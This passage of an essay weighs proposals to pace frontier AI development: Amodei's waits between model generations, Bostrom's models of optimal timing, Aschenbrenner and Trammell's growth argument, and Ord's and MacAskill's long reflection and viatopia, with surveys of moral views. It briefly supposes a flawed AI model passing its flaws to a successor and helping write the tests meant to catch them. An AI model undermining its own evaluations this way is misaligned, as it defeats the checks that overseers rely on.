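Some critics think the plan does far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a careful driver would stop instead of slowing down. He supposes that Claude goes through six more generations once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days at most.

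Even that figure is probably too high, because research doesn't stop during a wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the rule using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days, since researchers kept using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. A simplified calculation shows why the effect is so small. If each new AI model makes research one and a half times as fast, researchers get as much done in 60 days with the old one as in 40 with the new one, so each wait delays progress by 20 days. Over six generations that comes to 120 days, far less than the extra year or two Amodei wants.

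Others object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. A group of state lawmakers, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), asked the companies to agree on a pace immediately and to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. Parekh recounts that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, opposed Amodei's September proposal from the other direction.

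Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If only American companies waited, a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, and the year or two he hopes for would use up all of it. His plan therefore depends on some agreement with China. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, the proposal has been criticized in China as a "Cold War tactic".

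### What each view counts as the cost of delay

Nick Bostrom has defended opposite attitudes to delay, depending on whose lives he counts. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* began with the happy lives that an advanced civilisation could support among the stars. If ten billion people could live around each of the 10¹³ stars in our local supercluster, 10²³ could be alive at once. With lifespans of a century, each second of delay would mean about 3 × 10¹³ fewer lives, which he rounds up to 10¹⁴.

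Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care much more about safety than speed, even though this argument seems to favour hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of that time, which would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

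Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises their life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

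This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent, because the benefit to each person is so large that it outweighs even very poor odds. If better medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

That is a choice between launching now and never launching. When people can also wait, another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than the share of people who would die in the meantime, with small adjustments. Suppose that launching today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. With Bostrom's life expectancies, and treating all years of life as equally valuable, the best waits are:

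| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

Both very slow and very fast research favour an early launch, because waiting achieves too little when research is slow, and fast research soon finishes most of the work. Bostrom finds the same pattern, and also expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore often advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing before wide use.

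His model favours launching too early because it gives everyone the same constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. The 170,000 deaths a day that he cites add up to 62 million a year, only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Most people have decades left and lose little by waiting a few years. With the actual death rate, the best wait in the middle row rises from 3.2 years to roughly eight. An average rate also leaves out the conflict between old and young, since an 85-year-old with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year would want to launch at once, while a healthy 20-year-old could accept a wait of decades.

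Under the total view, the best wait is much longer on the same facts. If the only drawback of delay were a slightly shorter billion-year future, the best wait in that row would be about 79 years. If other dangers carried a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction, and superintelligence would remove them, it would be about 17 years. Bostrom left future generations out of the 2026 paper, so its conclusions don't contradict those of 2003. Even so, Häggström considers the 2026 paper's case for moving fast abhorrent in present circumstances, as he writes in *full speed ahead*.

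Gould and Bostock's 126 days can serve as a test case. The last column of this table gives the approximate reduction in extinction risk from AI, in percentage points, that would make up for such a delay:

| What someone cares about | Cost of a 126-day delay | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | up to 21 million deaths | 0.26 |
| All future people, if other extinction risks total 0.1% a year | those risks for 126 more days | 0.035 |
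| All future people, if there are no other risks | 126 days out of a billion years | 0.00000003 |
| Whether science is ever completed, if there are no other risks | none | any |

The first row assumes that superintelligence would prevent nearly every death, so its figure is an upper limit. Cutting the risk by a quarter of a percentage point is a modest requirement for a rule on a technology that might kill everyone, if the companies use the time well, but nobody has shown that a 60-day wait would achieve it.

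Perfectionists who value human achievement may also see a benefit in a delay, since it gives mathematicians a little longer to solve problems themselves. But those who care about discoveries regardless of who makes them will regret every month in which machines could have been making more. An objective list theorist could regret the loss of both welfare and knowledge, since a person who dies just before a cure also misses everything they would have gone on to learn.

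### Advancing progress and changing where it leads

A slowdown can postpone the same future or lead to a different one. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes this distinction by drawing humanity's history as a curve. Its height shows how well things are going at each moment, and the area under it is the total value. Advancing progress shifts the whole curve earlier, while other changes alter its height or length.

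Whether an advance ultimately does any good depends on what ends civilisation. Suppose welfare is 1 unit in the first year and rises by 1 unit a year. In one case, an asteroid ends civilisation after 100 years. In the other, civilisation destroys itself at the end of its first year at level 100, with a weapon that becomes possible at that level.

| Change | Asteroid after 100 years | Weapon at level 100 |
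|---|---|---|
| None | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| Progress one year ahead | 5,150 | 5,049 |
| Progress one year behind | 4,951 | 5,051 |

If the end comes on a fixed date, bringing progress forward by a year replaces the poor first year with an excellent one at the end, and a year's delay does the reverse. If progress causes the end, bringing progress forward only makes the end come sooner, while a year's delay adds one more year at the lowest level. Both effects are tiny compared with preventing the use of the weapon. Preventing its use would add 10,000 units if it allowed another hundred years at level 100.

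Ord's distinction helps explain why Amodei's plan could matter more than a 126-day delay would by itself. Postponing superintelligence by 126 days would leave a badly designed system just as dangerous. But Anthropic allows safety research to continue during the wait, and has begun to move more than a hundred technical staff from capability work to safety and security. If such measures let safety catch up, they change where progress leads, whereas slowing every kind of research equally would not.

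### Health, farm animals and weapons

Welfarists who want knowledge to keep growing rely on its effects being good on the whole. For people, the effects so far have been excellent. World life expectancy was roughly 32 years around 1900 and is about 73 now. In 1800 more than four in ten children died before their fifth birthday, compared with fewer than one in twenty today. Incomes have also risen enormously. Not all of this came from new knowledge, since cities also had to build sewers and governments had to pay for vaccines, but neither would have achieved much without knowledge of how diseases spread. A hedonist might want better evidence that people's feelings have improved as much as their health, but most parents would prefer today's child mortality rate even without that evidence.

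The record is much worse for animals. In the 1920s researchers identified vitamin D, which prevents rickets in children. It also let farmers raise chickens indoors all year, because birds kept out of the sun develop weak legs without it. Farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Roughly 30 billion farmed animals are alive at any time, or nearly four for every person. If modern life makes each year of a human life better by one unit, and the average farmed animal suffers by more than about a quarter of a unit a year, the animals' losses outweigh the human gains. Whether they suffer that much depends partly on what chickens' minds are like, which nobody has settled. More knowledge could also help the animals, for example by making it cheap to grow meat without them, but so far it has mostly made confining them cheaper.

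Knowledge has not clearly made humanity safer as a species, either. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and less than seven years later the United States used it to destroy two cities. In a 2020 book, Ord put the natural risk of existential catastrophe at about one in 10,000 per century, and the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six. Nearly all the difference comes from things people have learned to do. These estimates are one philosopher's judgements, but it is hard to see how anyone in 1800 could have deliberately ended civilisation.

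A welfarist can therefore be confident that growth in knowledge has helped people, much less confident that it has helped animals, and worried about extinction. The long record of human gains doesn't settle the worry about extinction, because only a civilisation that has survived can look back on its history. Chugg's claim that new problems are typically less severe than the ones they replace fits rickets better than nuclear weapons.

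### When faster growth makes catastrophe less likely

Even if new technology is dangerous, slowing down may be the wrong response. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, and the economist Philip Trammell have developed a model in which faster growth usually lowers the total chance of catastrophe. According to Bostrom, the original version, which Aschenbrenner published in 2020, is based on the idea that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing their use.

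Faster growth reduces the risk of extinction in two ways. First, civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If the dangerous period lasts 100 years, with a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the total risk falls to about 10 per cent. Second, as people get richer, they gain less from another car or holiday and have more to lose if the world ends, so they are willing to spend more on safety. Under good policy, the annual risk first rises with technology and then falls, and faster growth makes the safe period arrive sooner.

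The result reverses if much of the danger comes from the step into a new technology, instead of the years spent living with it. Going faster does not reduce the number of steps. Suppose that, besides the annual risk, the dangerous period contains 20 inventions, each with a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation when it first appears. People who hurry may also test each invention less carefully, which would raise that chance:

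| Risk per invention at double speed | Total risk, normal speed | Total risk, double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 26% |
| 1.5% | 33% | 33% |
| 2% | 33% | 40% |

With these invented figures, doubling the speed is a good idea only if it raises the danger of each step by less than about half.

Bad policy can also reverse the result. The model's second benefit depends on people turning wealth into safety, but the signatories of the July letter described companies and countries that can't realistically slow down alone. If institutions take ten years to respond to each new danger regardless of the pace of technology, faster growth means more dangers arrive before institutions have dealt with the earlier ones. Growth could also speed up weapons more than defences. If the risk never fell to a low level, there would be no safe period to reach, and faster growth would only bring catastrophe sooner.

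Self-improving AI fits the pessimistic assumptions better than most technologies do. Much of the danger comes from creating and first using a system that may be out of control, and a company that starts on the next model immediately has less time to study the last one. This supports a short wait before each big step, but not a general slowdown in vaccines, clean energy or methods for inspecting AI, all of which could shorten the time of perils. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument is strongest against a pause so long that people continue to face the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics with only today's defences.

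### Slowing down and the correction of errors

Someone who puts the growth of knowledge first could oppose a slowdown because it delays discoveries. But on the epistemic-growth view, the ability to notice and fix mistakes matters at least as much as discoveries, and a month's delay can either protect or damage that ability.

A flawed model that helps build its successor may pass on its flaws, and may also help write the tests meant to find them. Waiting gives people time to look for those flaws first. If evaluators found half of a model's remaining hidden flaws every 30 days, they would have found about 28 per cent after Anthropic's 14 days, 75 per cent after 60 days and 88 per cent after 90. On those assumptions, a defender of the epistemic-growth view should want Amodei's longer wait, although it would postpone later discoveries.

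Such a wait is useful only if there is something to examine. Amodei says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could hardly act in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous agents would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. A follower of Deutsch could make the same point against stopping now, since nobody can find all the faults of systems that don't exist yet.

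Test results must also be able to change what happens next. In Bostrom's model, safety tests improve the decision about when to launch, but he stresses that their value depends on whether the people in charge will act on a failure. If a company starts on the next model after 60 days whatever its evaluators find, the wait mostly just gives them time to write a report. Amodei's proposed law would address this by letting testers block training. But testers can also be wrong, so critics outside the companies and the government need enough information to challenge them. Anthropic's pause on general releases makes this harder, because independent researchers can't look for faults in a model they can't use. Embedded evaluators partly make up for this, but they are a small group.

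Bostrom lists several ways a pause could make errors harder to correct. An exemption for national security could move AI research into military programmes that the public can't examine. Governments might build a powerful control apparatus to enforce the pause and keep that apparatus afterwards. If chips and algorithms continued to improve in the meantime, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended, before people had learned from weaker systems. A short moratorium could also become a permanent ban.

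These dangers apply much more to a long or open-ended halt than to a 60-day wait between generations. Under the state lawmakers' condition that safety must first have overtaken capability, somebody has to decide when it has, and they could keep saying "not yet". A fixed wait ends unless testers give a reason to extend it. A person who puts knowledge first could therefore support Amodei's wait but oppose an open-ended moratorium, even if they thought the moratorium would prevent more accidents. A welfarist who expected the moratorium to save more lives would need a further reason to oppose it.

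## Keeping options open after superintelligence

The waits in Amodei's plan last 60 to 90 days. MacAskill and Ord have proposed a much longer one, the "long reflection", in which humanity, once it had made itself safe, would spend centuries or more working out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. In January 2026 MacAskill proposed a broader aim, "viatopia", a society well placed to reach an excellent future without having chosen which one. In both proposals learning comes first for a time, but accepting them doesn't require ranking knowledge above welfare.

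### The long reflection

Ord's plan has three phases, which *What is existential security* quotes from his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It then reflects on what it wants, and only afterwards starts to achieve its potential. The first phase is very demanding because small risks add up. With a risk of one in 10,000 a year, a civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years of reflection and practically no chance of surviving a million. To have a 99 per cent chance, it would have to reduce the annual risk to about one in a million over 10,000 years, or one in 100 million over a million years.

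Proposed lengths for the long reflection range from centuries to millions of years. According to EA Forum's *Long reflection*, Ord has written of "centuries (or more)", Wei Dai of thousands or millions of years, and MacAskill, in 2018, of perhaps a million. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces another 2018 interview, in which MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years. He compared this to someone thinking for at least a few minutes before choosing a career. The comparison is fair if civilisation has a billion years ahead of it, since 10,000 years is then the same proportion as 48 minutes of an 80,000-hour career.

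During the reflection, people would put off steps such as settling other star systems and genetically improving human biology, both examples from Ord that Overcoming Bias' *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* quotes. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell a very capable AI to find out what is right and then do it. He wanted AI systems to supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience, while people made the judgements, at least at first.

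### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill compares humanity to travellers lost in the wilderness, who should climb to higher ground before choosing a route. A footnote to the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, makes the idea more exact. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If we score that outcome at 100, three imaginary societies compare as follows:

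| Society's prospects | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of 90, 40% chance of 0 | 54 | yes |
| Certain to reach 45 | 45 | no |
| 60% chance of 90, 40% chance of −20 | 46 | no |

A secure and pleasant society can therefore fail the test if it has no prospect of becoming much better. The scores have to come from a moral view, so people with different moral views could disagree about whether a society passes. A hedonist might consider a society heading for a galaxy of happiness machines a viatopia, while a perfectionist might consider it a disaster.

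MacAskill hopes to avoid this problem by listing things that would help a society whatever its aims. He adapts the idea from John Rawls's "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. For a whole society, MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, ways to avoid war, gains from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A society also needs to be able to choose its direction, so he adds keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and arranging debates so that better arguments win. He thus counts scientific knowledge, like wealth, as useful for almost any purpose.

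The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia, but MacAskill no longer assumes that reflection must take very long. Ten billion people debating for 10,000 years would do 10¹⁴ person-years of thinking. Ten trillion AI researchers, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do as much in a year. However, AI would speed up only some of the work. People would still need time to follow the arguments, and nobody can find out in a year what it is like to spend seventy years in a new kind of community. MacAskill also mentions Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities try out different ideals and anyone may leave, so a viatopia could include much experimentation as well as debate.

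MacAskill contrasts his proposal, viatopia, with utopianism and with "protopianism", the futurist Kevin Kelly's name for solving the most urgent problems one at a time. Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and Chugg and Masrani recommend something close to it. When Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked whether viatopia was vacuous, MacAskill agreed that it was mainly a way to organise one's thinking, but said it did affect what people should do. Someone aiming for viatopia would oppose handing the world to an AI that pursues one person's favourite moral theory, as a utopian might. A protopian might build superintelligence as quickly as possible to end disease and poverty, but someone aiming for viatopia would accept slower progress on disease if it made a permanent disaster less likely.

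Wiblin replied that if AI might soon kill everyone, that is an urgent problem too. He is right that a follower of Popper could also favour caution. MacAskill makes the better point that many urgent problems will arrive together during the transition to superintelligence, and that a rule of solving the most urgent ones gives no way to rank a risk of tyranny against a cure for cancer.

### What learning first is worth

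Suppose that a society must choose between a future of happiness machines and a future of varied lives like the best ones today. Its members care only about welfare. They think there is a 60 per cent chance that the machines' bliss is as good as it looks, which would make that future worth 100, and a 40 per cent chance that it is shallow, which would make it worth only 10. The varied future is worth 60 either way. They can choose now or find out first:

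- Choose now
  - happiness machines: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64
  - varied lives: 60
- Learn first, then choose
  - 60 per cent chance that the bliss is good, so they build the machines: 100
  - 40 per cent chance that it is shallow, so they choose varied lives: 60
  - expected value before costs: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84

If they choose now, they should build the machines, and the expected value is 64. Learning first raises it to 84, so they should wait as long as waiting loses less than 20 in value. The whole gain comes from the case in which they learn that the bliss is shallow, because only that discovery would change their choice.

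The cost may take the form of danger. If either choice would make society safe at once, but the period of inquiry carries some risk of extinction, waiting is better only when the chance of surviving it is above 64/84, or about 76 per cent:

| Length of inquiry | Highest annual risk at which waiting wins |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.7% |
| 100 years | 0.27% |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 37,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 3.7 million |

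Given these numbers, a century of inquiry makes sense even in a fairly dangerous world, but a million years of it makes sense only after something like Ord's first phase.

A pure welfarist can therefore put learning ahead of almost everything else for a while, since the calculation gives no value to knowledge itself.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use the same method in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They imagine a foundation with $10 million to spend either on malaria prevention, which buys a year of healthy life for $100, or on campaigns to get hens out of cages. The foundation's head is 99 per cent sure that cage-free conditions have no moral value, and gives a 1 per cent chance to the view that helping one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. On that view, the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million healthy years, against 100,000 for malaria prevention. Learning the truth therefore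 has a 1 per cent chance of gaining 3.7 million healthy years, or 37,000 in expectation. Even though she is nearly certain of the answer, at $100 a year she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to learn it.

Philosophers cannot provide certainty. In the example of the two futures, an inquiry that was right 80 per cent of the time would raise the expected value from 64 to 75.2, a gain of 11.2, compared with 20 for one that was always right. An inquiry that was right only 54 per cent of the time would add nothing, because society should build the machines whatever it reported. How much time to spend on reflection therefore depends on how good people are at moral inquiry, and they have much less evidence about that than about the accuracy of weather forecasts.

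### Inquiry with and without a final stage

A follower of Deutsch would agree that the society should not commit itself yet, but would disagree with Ord that inquiry prepares for a later choice, because Deutsch expects no point at which that choice is made. The Marginalian (2011) quotes him asking whether progress must end in catastrophe or in some kind of completion, and answering that it is unbounded. Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch* describes him as rejecting every end point, including a utopia that maximizes human happiness. He considers the belief that we can reach final solutions the greatest threat to progress.

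The example can show where he and a welfarist disagree. Suppose the inquiry is already right 80 per cent of the time, each further century halves the remaining chance of error, and each century of waiting loses 1 unit. The next century is worth 4.4 units, the one after it 2.2, and the third 1.1. A fourth would be worth 0.55, so the welfarist stops after three. A perfectionist who values each century of inquiry at an extra half unit for its own sake would continue for a fourth and then stop too. Someone who put the growth of knowledge above everything else would never have a reason to stop.

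Deutsch could also object that the calculation compares only two futures, when the best one may be something nobody has thought of. This gives even a welfarist a reason to prefer a choice that people can revise. If the society acted on a verdict that was 80 per cent reliable, and later generations could easily correct half of the mistakes, it would gain as much as it would from waiting another century. It should accept some loss of efficiency to keep that possibility, though it might not accept a very large one. Some actions are also irreversible, such as sending a probe to another galaxy at close to the speed of light.

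A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested viatopia "all the way down", a society that never gives a final answer about how to live. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, mentions a similar idea from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, that people should reflect carefully at every step instead of once before a grand decision. MacAskill's definition allows this, because he counts the whole history of a society as its outcome, and the best history might be one in which people keep revising their aims. The idea is harder to fit into Ord's three phases.

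Deutsch's followers object to the start of the long reflection as well as its end. People learn about ways of life partly by trying them, so a society that put off every bold step would have less to learn from. The critic Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, doubts that anyone could "solve moral philosophy" in a vacuum. This objection is weaker against a viatopia made up of many experimenting communities.

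### Reflection that never ends

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection could itself turn into stasis. Within a few decades, ordinary choices about work, technology and family life add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. He argues in Overcoming Bias that preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger coordination between governments than preventing nuclear war, and would amount to world government. People who grew up under it would come to see a static world as proper. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. In a hypothetical case where twenty groups each independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to end it, the chance that all of them agreed would be only 12 per cent.

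In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of Hanson's essay, one commenter replied that society only needs to forbid changes that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on how many resources we would use to undo a change, and that with enough resources, perhaps only total extinction is irreversible. This makes a general ban on irreversible change hard to define. A short list of forbidden acts, such as launching probes to other galaxies, would be easier to define and would leave most of life unrestricted. Ord would rather have the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints than a single world state.

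Another commenter thought Hanson underestimated how well people cope with a static society, since most of human history was static. But if people settle into stasis easily, they are more likely to stay there, which is what Hanson fears. The commenter also thought an endless reflection would be better than extinction or a future full of suffering. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a world where copies of human minds run on computers. He would prefer even an unconstrained version of that world to an endless reflection, so the disagreement is partly about values.

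Society may also have to make some irreversible decisions before it has time to reflect on them. The EA Forum entry reports the criticism that nobody can remove nearly all existential risk without large, permanent choices about global government, space settlement and human enhancement, which are the choices people hoped to reflect on. This is a strong objection to a plan with separate phases. MacAskill's newer proposal handles it better because he lists low risk and open options side by side, and a society can trade some of one for more of the other.

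Hanson's worry still applies to one route to viatopia. *Why Viatopia is Important* describes a global constitutional convention that people keep extending as they find more to consider. Rulers could use the same repeated extensions to stay in power. The convention would be safer if its mandate lapsed unless a large majority renewed it, because a small group could not then prolong it by refusing to agree.

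A long reflection could also reverse moral progress. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill counted feminism, democracy and the abolition of slavery among gains that humanity could have lost. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether another thousand years might undo them if moral progress is a random walk and we have been lucky. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not in general a random walk, because many forces influence what people believe. But some of those forces push towards worse beliefs, and a reflecting society would need to know whether they outweighed the others.

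### Who decides in the meantime

While society reflects, somebody has to enforce the rules that keep its options open. David Mathers, a commenter on MacAskill's essay, pointed out that it did not mention the concentration of power or wealth. In a later 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill made the distribution of power his first question about any viatopia. He said that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrating power, because fewer actors could then build a dangerous AI or a bioweapon. He disagrees, because any single actor would probably have the wrong moral view and keep it even after reflection. He also argues that people who win absolute power, such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao, are unusually cruel, and that a ruler without equals hears few good objections.

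The risk of capture can reverse the result of the earlier calculation. Suppose choosing now would be safe, but somebody might seize power during the inquiry and impose their own future. If that future would be worth nothing, waiting is still better as long as the chance of a seizure is below 24 per cent. If it would be worth −100, the limit falls to 11 per cent. Someone who scored it at −1,000 because of the suffering it would contain should wait only if the chance were below 2 per cent.

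Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, makes a related objection on behalf of people who care most about preventing suffering. Advocates of reducing extinction risk often say that it keeps options open, since wiser descendants can decide not to settle space. Gloor answers that if wise and compassionate people control the future, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes, and that most of the expected suffering comes from futures in which such people lose control. So survival alone does little to preserve the option that suffering-focused people want, and they have more reason to try to influence who will hold power.

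MacAskill's biggest worry about spreading power widely is extortion, which could also ruin the bargain over the galaxies. Markets would not solve the problem of power, either. A commenter named Simon proposed them as a form of viatopia, arguing that without market failures they maximise social welfare. Ord pointed out that economists have proved only that such markets reach a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and a world with one very happy person and eight billion miserable ones can meet that condition. A good result may also require an enormous redistribution, which only somebody with political power can carry out.

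### People who don't agree or don't care

Reflection improves the future only if people reach better views and then act on them. Wei Dai, commenting on MacAskill's essay, doubts that people will reach better views. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society can't easily arrange for the better ones to win, and many people hold moral views partly to gain status. Dai thinks this calls for a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy. *The Long (Self-)Correction* adds that people are poor judges of their own philosophical ability, so more time for thinking, or AI systems that sincerely help, might not be enough.

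MacAskill is unsure how far people's views would converge after careful thought. He can imagine large parts of humanity coming to agree, but also eight billion people holding eight billion different views. But he expects the most likely failure to be that people accept an argument without acting on it, as they can with arguments for vegetarianism or giving to charity. In the example, if there were only a one-in-ten chance that society would act on the discovery that the machines' bliss was shallow, the discovery would be worth 2 units instead of 20.

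In 2018 MacAskill hoped that reflection would produce a goal everyone could share. By 2026 he thought it more promising for a minority with good values to trade with everybody else, as in the bargain over the galaxies. Arel is more optimistic about winning broad support, arguing that most people are content once they have enough, and that AI could easily give them enough. That may be true of their own comfort, but it doesn't follow that they would leave the rest of the universe to the people who had thought hardest about it.

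Mathers also doubted that people who are so bad at describing utopia would be any better at describing viatopia. There is a fairly good answer for some items, such as avoiding nuclear war, because nearly every aim is easier to achieve without one. The answer is weaker for items that presuppose a view about how to live. In a review of MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, Joshua Stein argues that openness and flexibility are themselves controversial values, which later generations may regret. He still considers openness the most prudent choice. One reason to agree is that a society that comes to regret its openness can still close itself, but may be unable to reopen afterwards.

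### The price for people now alive

Any delay to medicine leads to deaths, and everyone now alive would die before a delay of centuries ended. One participant in the discussion of Hanson's essay asked what would happen to research on ageing. Ending ageing might count as an irreversible change, especially if Planck was right that new ideas win because older generations die. But the participant thought it unrealistic to expect people to pay for research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding anyone to live past 120 for the next few thousand years.

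As with slowing AI, the total view can justify a very long delay, whereas a welfarist who counts only people now alive has a strong reason to reject a period of reflection if it would delay medical progress. Reflection need not do that; in 2018 MacAskill expected humanity to deal with poverty and other urgent problems before reaching the long reflection, and his list for viatopia includes abundance and technology. Postponing the settlement of distant galaxies would do very little harm to people now alive, because almost none of them plan to take part in it.

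## How much weight each view should get

Strategists have to decide what to support before a long reflection is over, while well-informed people still disagree about what makes a future good. They therefore need to know how wide the disagreement is and how to choose despite it.

### What philosophers and the public think

The best evidence about philosophers is *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. Two of its hundred questions are especially relevant:

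| Question | Answer | Accept or lean towards it |
|---|---|---|
| What is wellbeing? | Objective list theory | 53.2% |
| | Desire satisfaction | 18.6% |
| | Hedonism or a similar view | 12.7% |
| | Other | 20.1% |
| Would you enter the experience machine? | No | 76.9% |
| | Yes | 13.3% |
| | Other | 9.7% |

Some people endorsed more than one theory of wellbeing, so those shares add up to more than 100 per cent. About 970 people answered the wellbeing question, compared with about 1,640 for the experience machine, because most respondents saw the wellbeing question only if they volunteered for extra questions.

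Objective list theorists are welfarists, and knowledge is only one of the goods they usually list, so the 53 per cent support for their theory does not show that a majority puts knowledge above welfare. Someone could accept the theory and still think that a close friendship adds more to a life than any amount of physics. The question was also about what is good for a person, and neither it nor any other question in the survey settled whether a discovery has value when it improves nobody's life. Refusals to enter the experience machine add little evidence, since many of them in experiments stemmed from family ties or doubts about the machine.

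When one survey question asked for the most important aim of philosophy, 56 per cent of respondents chose understanding, 42 per cent chose truth or knowledge, and 13 per cent chose happiness. But someone can believe that the aim of philosophy is understanding without believing that understanding matters more than happiness.

Surveys of the public offer slightly more direct evidence. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. About two-thirds of each sample thought extinction within a century would be bad, and the loss of all human progress was among the reasons they endorsed most strongly. Welfarists could give that reason too, if by progress they mean medicine and prosperity. In the researchers' separate experiment, teaching Americans to reason with expected value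 did not change how highly they ranked preventing extinction. So people's stated priorities may not come from weighing outcomes as strategists do.

Two other studies suggest that many people don't simply add up welfare. The conference abstract *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* reports that participants preferred a million people at a time for 300,000 years to a billion at a time for 300 years, though the total number of people and their happiness were the same in both. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports that 69 per cent of 198 British respondents chose a world of 2 million people living to 100 over one of 64 million living to 75. The larger world contains 24 times as many years of life, so the total view strongly favours it if those years are about equally good. Neither result shows that people value knowledge in particular.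 They may like a long history because it leaves room for progress, or just because an early end sounds sad.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews with 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. The largest group, 18.8 per cent, mainly wanted to do better work, while 9.4 per cent wanted AI to solve large social problems and 8.4 per cent wanted help with learning. But the interviewer had asked what AI would do "for you", which invites people to talk about their own lives rather than the long-run future.

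*My hobby running deranged surveys* reports informal American polls on what would make the world better. Only 51 per cent favoured a world in which everybody could live well and work on whatever they liked while robots did the rest, and 25 per cent opposed it. A perfectionist could argue that this shows people value effort over comfort, but it might also show that they distrust any offer that sounds too good to be true, as one reader suggested. Support fell to 38 per cent when magic rather than robots provided the goods. Because this change of wording moved support by 13 points, a strategist shouldn't use a poll to set moral weights.

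The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* collected answers from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. On average, they favoured somewhat more effort on "better futures", meaning work to improve the futures in which humanity survives (+0.51 on a scale from −2, much less, to +2, much more). A hedonist and a perfectionist could both support that work while hoping for very different futures. One commenter estimated that the invited group represented only about 30 per cent of thinking about the subject.

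None of these surveys included a choice between a happier future and one in which knowledge keeps growing. They show that people disagree about related questions, but not how many would put knowledge first.

### Disagreement between equally informed people

Suppose two strategists know the same facts and arguments and are equally careful, but one is 90 per cent confident in welfarism and the other 50 per cent. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, and disagree about how each should respond on learning the other's view.

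The conciliatory answer is that each should move towards the other, perhaps all the way to 70 per cent. The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of two friends who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, neither has reason to assume the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident.

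The steadfast answer is that a person may sometimes keep their view. If one friend did the sum correctly, her calculation is a good reason to believe the answer is $43, and the other friend's error doesn't weaken that reason. Two people may also be able to weigh the same evidence differently without either making a mistake. In the PhilPapers survey, 70 per cent of respondents thought that people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19 per cent thought they can't.

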